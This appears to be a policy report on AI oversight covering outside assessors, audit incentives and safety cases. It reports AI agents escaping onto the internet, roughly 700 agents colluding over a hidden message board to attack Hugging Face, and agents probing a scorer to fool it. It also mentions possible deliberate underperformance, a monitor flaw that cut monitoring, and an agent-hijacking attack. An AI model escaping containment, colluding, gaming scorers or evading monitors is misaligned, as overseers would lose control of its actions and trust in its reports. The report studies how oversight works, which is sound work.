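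Counting delays could reward a company that neglects safeguards until the last month and has to postpone over one that builds them early and passes its reviews on time. A company that expected praise for delays could also set an early target date and miss it. The Astra and November cases show how hard it is for outsiders to know the original date.

A delay can still be valuable when people use the time. OpenAI's September pause let its staff find and close ways out of its research systems. A delay can also help people outside the company if network defenders get the model before attackers do. They can then repair flaws that the model finds, so it does less harm when it reaches everyone. In such cases, the length of the delay matters less than what people did with it and whether a second test shows that the repairs worked. By that standard, the August pause partly succeeded. OpenAI strengthened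 its systems and extended its monitoring, but a model found another way onto the internet within weeks.

Some people also value delay because they think AI as a whole is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back. On this view, slowing down is useful in itself, but only if the whole field slows down. A pause at one company may let a rival catch up, and pausing one stage of work may barely delay the final model if staff can work on something else. Anthropic's smaller research projects, for example, are continuing during its delay.

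Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects a slowdown that long to require an international agreement, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to help bring one about. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree largely because they have different views of how hard it is to make very capable systems safe. A hundred engineers could do a good deal in six weeks if Amodei is right, but the delays of 2026 were far too short if Lifland is, however well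 the companies used them.

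## Do outside assessors change outcomes?

Developers themselves ran most of the tests behind the stops of 2026 and chose what to publish about them. An outside assessor can check such results and may find faults that staff overlooked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protecting against blind spots and fostering trust as reasons for inviting outsiders to test the company's models. An assessor who sees very little may still foster trust, so it matters what the developer lets the assessor examine and who has to act on the findings.

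### Four kinds of outside assessment

| Kind | Access it needs | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, preferably with its written reasoning and a version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | How the company uses and monitors its models internally |
| Checking compliance with a framework | Records of tests and decisions, staff | Skipped tests, missing safeguards, overruled advice | Faults in the framework itself |
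| Investigating an incident | Logs, the models involved, the staff who responded | What happened and why | Similar weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident |
| Working inside the company | Internal systems, documents and staff, much as an employee has | Gaps that depend on the company's own set-up | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Most outside assessors test a model through a programming interface and never see the company's own systems. When the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, its raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

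To check compliance, an assessor needs the company's records more than its model. Such a check could reveal that staff had skipped a required test.

An incident investigation starts from a known failure. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the models deceived people or colluded with one another. It wants them to then trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

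*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that gives assessors the most access, in which they work inside the company almost as an employee would. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester working through a programming interface would have had little chance of finding it.

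For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which confidential details it could publish. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model launches, which could expose dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

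### Repairs after outside tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws after the launch, which could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

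OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The British AI Security Institute tested versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards removed, met with the company weekly, and submitted reports that also led to fixes. Some of that testing happened before GPT-5 launched, so it may have changed the model that customers received.

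These repairs are direct safety work, and companies made them because outsiders found something. But a repair that takes a day is easy for a company to make, so we cannot infer from it whether the company would hold back a model on an outsider's advice. The clearest cancellation of 2026, of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed OpenAI's own tests. To show that an assessor had changed a release, we would need to know what the assessor recommended beforehand and what the company had planned to do.

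### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to keep an assessor honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. In 1996, its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

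Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
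- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of these plants too, so they could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones.

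Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because these attracted little attention. The table shows the share of readings for soot and other airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
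| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not just from attracting more honest auditors.

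About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at the plants with reformed audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11.

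The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was below 1.5 times the limit, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest audit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, which suggests that many plants that improved were still breaking the law.

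Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it separately. They also warn that the gains might fade over time, for instance if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

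### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were professionally qualified and could lose their licences, but they still misreported when plants could choose a lenient auditor. AI developers also choose their assessors, and sometimes pay them. The marketing blog Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing that doesn't depend on their results. This removes a direct reward for favourable findings, but assessors who hope to be invited back may still have a reason to be lenient.

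Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy in AI. Pollution auditors have a legal limit and standard instruments, so a second engineer can repeat the first one's reading. AI assessors often have no agreed measure, and a second assessor could repeat the work only if the developer granted the same access. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier developer. Random assignment is less useful when there are few candidates and each needs weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first get to know a client.

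A small field may have one advantage because a well-known assessor has more reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues point out that reporting in American finance went wrong even in markets with very few firms.

The largest difference between the pollution audits and AI assessments is that honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator could close a plant. When an AI assessor works by invitation, the developer decides what to do about bad findings. Paying assessors from a central fund would not solve this problem, because they would still need the developer's permission to do the assessment.

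### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of such dependence. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee contracted by METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI initially agreed to two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

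The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These findings helped outsiders understand the incident much better than if they had known only that a break-in had occurred.

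The return visits gave the investigators better evidence. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each one. From the results, they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without this check, they would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

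OpenAI still set important limits on the investigation. It chose the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. The investigators interviewed nine researchers, but they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve records directly from OpenAI's systems.

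Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that METR would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones treated the reliance on AI as evidence that the study was incomplete. METR largely concedes this, but says nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI.

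METR took no payment for the work, although it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. It needs good relations with developers, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these concerns affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR could say whether the redactions mattered, and it states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

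OpenAI drew on the investigation in its own report. But the agreed scope excluded the repairs, so the investigators could not tell the public whether the repairs would work. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after METR published.

### From pledge to agreement

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded assessors on a continuing basis whether or not other companies did. Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent assessors access like an employee's. As Charnock and colleagues note, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

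OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and its partners, as quoted and described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
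| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

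ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. This is deeper access than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI keeps control over much of this access. Mother Jones reports that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team may interview. It can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

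Apollo's terms for publication are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff often switched off a monitor, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of any employee's account that Apollo can't verify independently.

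#### Does this fulfil Altman's promise?

thezvi welcomes the agreements and calls the four assessors good choices, but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they may talk to. None of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's task extremely narrow, though he considered the projects reasonable as a first step. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour.

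Mother Jones objected that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company under investigation has the final say on much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises appear in the parties' own announcements.

OpenAI responds that it wrote its procedures with input from the assessors and had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It adds that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements, and it describes the agreements as a first phase. These are good reasons to start small, but they do not explain why a company should choose which employees an assessor may interview, since a confidentiality agreement could protect secrets whichever employees the assessor chose.

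Commentators also disagree about why OpenAI acted. thezvi credits the company for doing this when nobody was forcing it to. In ITPro's view, the company had to act because of political pressure. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also support its commitments under an accord with the White House.

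### Three dismissed researchers

In October, before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and got no good answer.

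The three have firsthand knowledge of the company's dealings with assessors, but they also have a grievance against it. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being helpful. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Homewood and colleagues observe in their 2025 work on compliance reviews that staff may tell an onsite reviewer things in casual conversation that they would not put in writing, including worries they have never raised with management. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably keep such worries to themselves, and the assessor won't know what is missing.

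### What fuller access would involve

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors first examine how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models are aligned. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. The assessment should be continuous, because a company's systems change constantly and a fix that works one month may fail the next.

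Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether the omissions mattered. Apollo's terms nearly meet this standard on redaction, but not on duration or the freedom to choose whom to interview.

Charnock and colleagues also want a named senior employee to be responsible for reviewing the findings, with serious or unresolved problems going to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish a plan saying which recommendations it would adopt, then publish progress reports. As the practice matures, assessors should take the worst unresolved problems to a government body. This would provide part of what made the Gujarat audits effective, if that body had the power to act.

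Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting outside assessors in. An assessor may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period like the one-year ban on some American bank examiners taking jobs at banks they have supervised. A written finding can also end up in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on the incident. If assessment stays voluntary, a company that invites assessors in takes on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

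Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could ease these worries by letting a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes. That would undermine the published reports. Suppose assessors examine ten companies and find serious faults at four, and three of those four withdraw. The public would see seven reports, only one of which reported any serious faults, and might estimate the rate at 14% instead of 40%. Assessors could limit this problem by announcing each assessment at the start and disclosing any withdrawal.

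Homewood and colleagues point out that hosting reviewers also takes up the time of engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers. Charnock and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. Their judgement is reasonable, but it is based on two short exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and on practice in industries such as banking and nuclear power.

### What is law and what is only a promise

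Altman's and Amodei's pledges are public promises, and the November agreements commit OpenAI only to particular projects. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord that OpenAI mentions. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could go back on its promise of outside assessments without breaking the law.

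The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring signatories to have suitably qualified independent evaluators test their models. As Charnock and colleagues explain, this requirement concerns evaluations of models, whereas Illinois has legislated for checks on the companies. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements.

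A yearly audit required by law is harder to abandon than a pledge. It also covers whether the company follows its own rules, which none of OpenAI's four assessors is to examine. However, the developer hires the auditor. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit audits or face closure, and the auditors they hired falsely reported more than a quarter of the readings as compliant.

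## What separates working oversight from compliance for show?

A law that requires an audit cannot ensure that the auditor is thorough. In medicine, the chemical industry and military aviation, researchers or investigators have examined the results of safety procedures that looked convincing on paper.

### A surgical checklist with two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre to check, for example, the patient's identity and whether any sponges are missing. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing it at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had it afterwards.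 The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11% to 7%.

Ontario's hospitals saw no such improvement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and complications barely changed. The study was large enough that a true fall of more than about 20% in the odds of death is unlikely, so its results do not fit those from the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved.

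Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals also had local teams who trained the staff, and without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of their improvement came from the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, suggested in an editorial on the Ontario study that the hospitals had probably not actually used the checklist. The Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a ticked box doesn't show that anyone stopped and listened. AI companies face the same problem when they count completed evaluations.

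### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on issues such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish members that broke them.

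King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. They found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved more slowly than other companies. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so this doesn't prove that membership slowed their improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that the programme's codes sped it up. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The trade association that ran the programme later required members to get certification from outside auditors.

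The promises AI companies made in Seoul resemble the early programme. Several companies never published the safety framework they had promised, and the agreement gave nobody the power to penalise them.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot pipe, a danger that design changes had created decades before.

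The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a kind of argument that safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, and the Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005. According to *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report (2009), BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving the ministry the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

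Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. He thought a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Rae and Alexander describe a similar attitude at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when managers willingly spent heavily on safety analysis but were very reluctant to believe there were real problems.

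Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

### How a safety case for AI would work

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the explanation typically rests on one of three arguments:

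- the model lacks the ability to cause the harm;
- safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability;
- the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Each needs different evidence. A model's failure on a hacking test supports the first, although the model may have deliberately underperformed. For the second, researchers have to test the safeguards by attacking them. The third is the hardest to support, because researchers have to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested.

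According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which usually includes the parts they control, and specifying the conditions in which people will use it. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they cannot control. The work continues from the start of development until the system is retired.

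It is hard to say where the boundary between an AI agent in training and its surroundings should be, because the agent may reach software that its designers thought of as part of those surroundings. A general-purpose model also has no short list of conditions of use. Engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use, but a capable agent may find a way around a barrier by itself. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work.

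### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its research models reached the internet, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In the proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

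*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. The training team writes a case covering the model's alignment, the barriers that contain it and how its behaviour is monitored. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

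The rules also apply after training starts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. Auditors should get enough access to check the case's claims. The leader responsible for a run answers for its safety in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and the changes it made.

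According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends attacking every service that a model could touch during training, in effect treating those services as part of the system. It also recommends keeping records of agents' work in storage that nobody can overwrite. Such records would have made METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack easier, because the investigators had to estimate how many of the relevant transcripts they had.

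#### Would it have caught the Nimrod's faults?

Parts of the proposal address what went wrong with the Nimrod. Somebody has to argue that the system is unsafe, which makes it harder to assume it is safe. An automatic pause works even when the person on duty is distracted or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. Three people with separate vetoes are a stronger check than an advisory group whose advice the chief executive can reject, as under OpenAI's 2025 framework.

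But the reviewers are all senior managers at the company that wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would like the board and the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power to stop isn't concentrated at one level of management. thezvi calls the plan far better than current practice but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. thezvi would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a barrier stops it. Reviewers could then learn about the model from a blocked attempt, without anyone having been harmed.

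The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI partly filled this gap with the staged safety reviews it described in November.

#### Safety cases as a stamp of approval

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making safety cases the main way to control the speed of AI development. Westover considers a stricter scheme than OpenAI's, in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's argument doesn't convince them. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. The likely result is "safetywashing or regulatory capture", with companies carrying on as before but with official approval.

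This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, because executives are under more commercial pressure than outside auditors. Westover also objects that a scheme which only blocks dangerous releases would act too late. That objection applies less to OpenAI's plan, because its rules concern training, but they still let the company train at full speed until a case fails.

A defender could reply that some of the plan doesn't depend on mature science. Engineers can check whether a run pauses when nobody answers an alert, and even an unconvincing safety case contains specific claims that critics can challenge. Westover wants the government to slow AI development while researchers work out how to assess risk properly. One proposal would prohibit companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether safety cases would add to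 other restraints or replace them. One sign of which is happening would be whether OpenAI's leaders ever veto a run that its owners badly want.

### Eight criteria

The three older cases and the evidence on AI suggest eight questions to ask about any review. Some are much better supported than others.

| Criterion | Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pay and tenure | Can the company punish a reviewer for an unwelcome finding? | Randomised experiment on pay, case studies on tenure |
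| Planted defects | How many known faults do the reviewers catch? | An undercover test, and an experiment on a similar check |
| Power to stop | What happens to a project that fails? | Comparisons without random assignment |
| Follow-up on conditions | Who checks that the team did what it promised? | Papers traced between conferences, a case study |
| Timing | Can the team still change the design? | Interviews and surveys |
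| Access | Can reviewers choose what they examine? | Case studies |
| A threshold fixed in advance | Which result would stop the work? | Case studies and argument |
| A public record of refusals | How many projects did reviewers refuse or restrict? | Argument |

#### Evidence from experiments

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors independently of the companies they audit. But it tested several changes together, so a company that copied only the central fund might gain much less.

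Independence of tenure means that a company cannot easily dismiss a reviewer or cancel an assessment. Google dissolved its outside council after nine days, and other companies laid off their ethics staff. These cases show the danger is real, but no experiment has measured how much secure tenure would improve oversight. Rotating reviewers is not enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors had to rotate and still misreported.

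Planted defects are known faults slipped into a review to see whether the reviewers notice. They expose reviewers who are honest but cannot find the fault. The US Government Accountability Office used this method when it sent three review boards a fictitious medical study, and one approved it. Gujarat's engineers did something similar when they repeated some of the auditors' readings, a check that exposes dishonest auditors.

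An AI company could test its review board by having someone outside the board alter a test report or train a model with a hidden fault, then submit it in the ordinary way. That person would have to keep a list of the planted cases and withdraw each one before launch. The cases would also have to look real, because reviewers who recognise a test may take more care than usual.

#### Comparisons and traced cases

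Responsible Care shows how little a code may achieve when nobody can punish a breach. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear closure, and they improved most. Sanctions were not assigned at random in either case, so other differences may have contributed. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies rarely describe the jobs that would carry the authority to punish breaches. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

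A condition changes little if nobody checks that it was met. When Nishi and colleagues traced papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical problems, about half came back with no visible change related to the concern. The Nimrod's safety case had hazards marked for further work that no one completed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessors list in every report which of their recommendations the company has not yet addressed. A stricter rule would delay a launch until someone outside the product team had confirmed that the problem was fixed.

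Ethics staff at technology companies reported more influence when they joined a project at the design stage. Timing now also matters because risks are emerging earlier, during development itself, as *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, happened during a test. A company still needs a later review to check what the team actually built.

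#### Evidence from cases and argument

METR's discovery of a hidden flaw in Anthropic's monitoring shows why access matters. Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced assessments on dates the assessor chooses, similar to the surprise visits by Gujarat's engineers. These would prevent a company from tidying up beforehand. Nobody has compared assessors with different levels of access to the same company. Such a comparison would show how much each extra permission helps.

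The case for setting a threshold in advance comes partly from studies of accidents. Rae and Alexander cite the "normalisation of deviance", an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain why the space shuttle programme did not react to growing evidence of danger. Once people are used to one warning sign, the next looks normal. A written limit gives them something to compare it with. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible, and they recommend pairing each danger threshold with a required level of protection. For example, if a model passes a certain hacking test, its safeguards must keep attackers' success rate below a stated level. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

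A fixed threshold can still be in the wrong place, and a company can delete it, as xAI did with the numbers in its draft framework. Thresholds should still be specific, but companies should have to explain each change publicly.

Publishing refusals gives outsiders the numbers they need to estimate how strict a board is. A useful record would also count the conditions the board imposed, the projects that were withdrawn and the decisions that executives overruled. It could give totals for each kind of product without revealing trade secrets. A board might refuse a few harmless projects to look strict, so outsiders should read the record together with the results of tests using planted defects.

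### Appraising an invented board

Suppose a company's board reviews 40 launches in a year. It refuses none and sets conditions on 12, and the teams meet the conditions for nine of those 12 before launch. Someone outside the board also plants ten serious defects, and the board catches four. Assume that 20% of launches reach the board with a serious defect, and that the board wrongly reports a serious defect in 5% of sound launches.

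The formula for what an approval is worth then gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 = 13.6%.

When the board reviews a launch and finds no serious defect, the chance that the launch has one falls from 20% to about 13%.

On these figures, the board should report a serious defect in 12% of launches, or about five of the 40. If it refused every launch with a reported serious defect, the probability of a year without refusals would be only 0.6%. The board refused none, so it almost certainly turns its findings into conditions, and its value depends on whether teams meet them. It set 12 conditions, so most of them probably concerned lesser matters.

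Eight of the 40 launches would start with a serious defect, and the board would catch 3.2 of these on average. If teams repair three quarters of the defects caught, the same share as for all the conditions, they would remove 2.4 defects and 5.6 would reach the public.

| Arrangement | Defective launches out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No board | 8.0 | 20% |
| The board as it is | 5.6 | 14% |
| Teams meet every condition | 4.8 | 12% |
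| The board catches 80% of defects | 3.2 | 8% |
| Both improvements | 1.6 | 4% |

The board changes products, so it is not a ritual. It is worth keeping if its reviews cost less than the harm from two or three defective launches. But the company would mislead people if it advertised the board's approval as proof of safety, since about one approved launch in seven would still have a serious defect.

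Catching more defects would help most. The company should start with the six planted defects that the board missed. If they all appear only in long conversations, for instance, a new test might find most of them. If the board missed them because it read documents that the product team had selected, it needs access to the model itself. Reducing false alarms would spare teams some work but would hardly make an approval more informative, since eliminating them entirely would lower the 13.6% only to 13.0%.

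The three unmet conditions also matter, because teams may have skipped the most expensive repairs. In the worst case, all three concerned serious defects, so the board would have removed almost none and 19.5% of launches would be defective. Meeting every condition would lower that to 12%. Catching 80% of defects but still leaving three unrepaired would lower it slightly further, to 11.5%, but would probably take longer to achieve. The board could immediately ask for a rule that no team may launch with a serious condition unmet.

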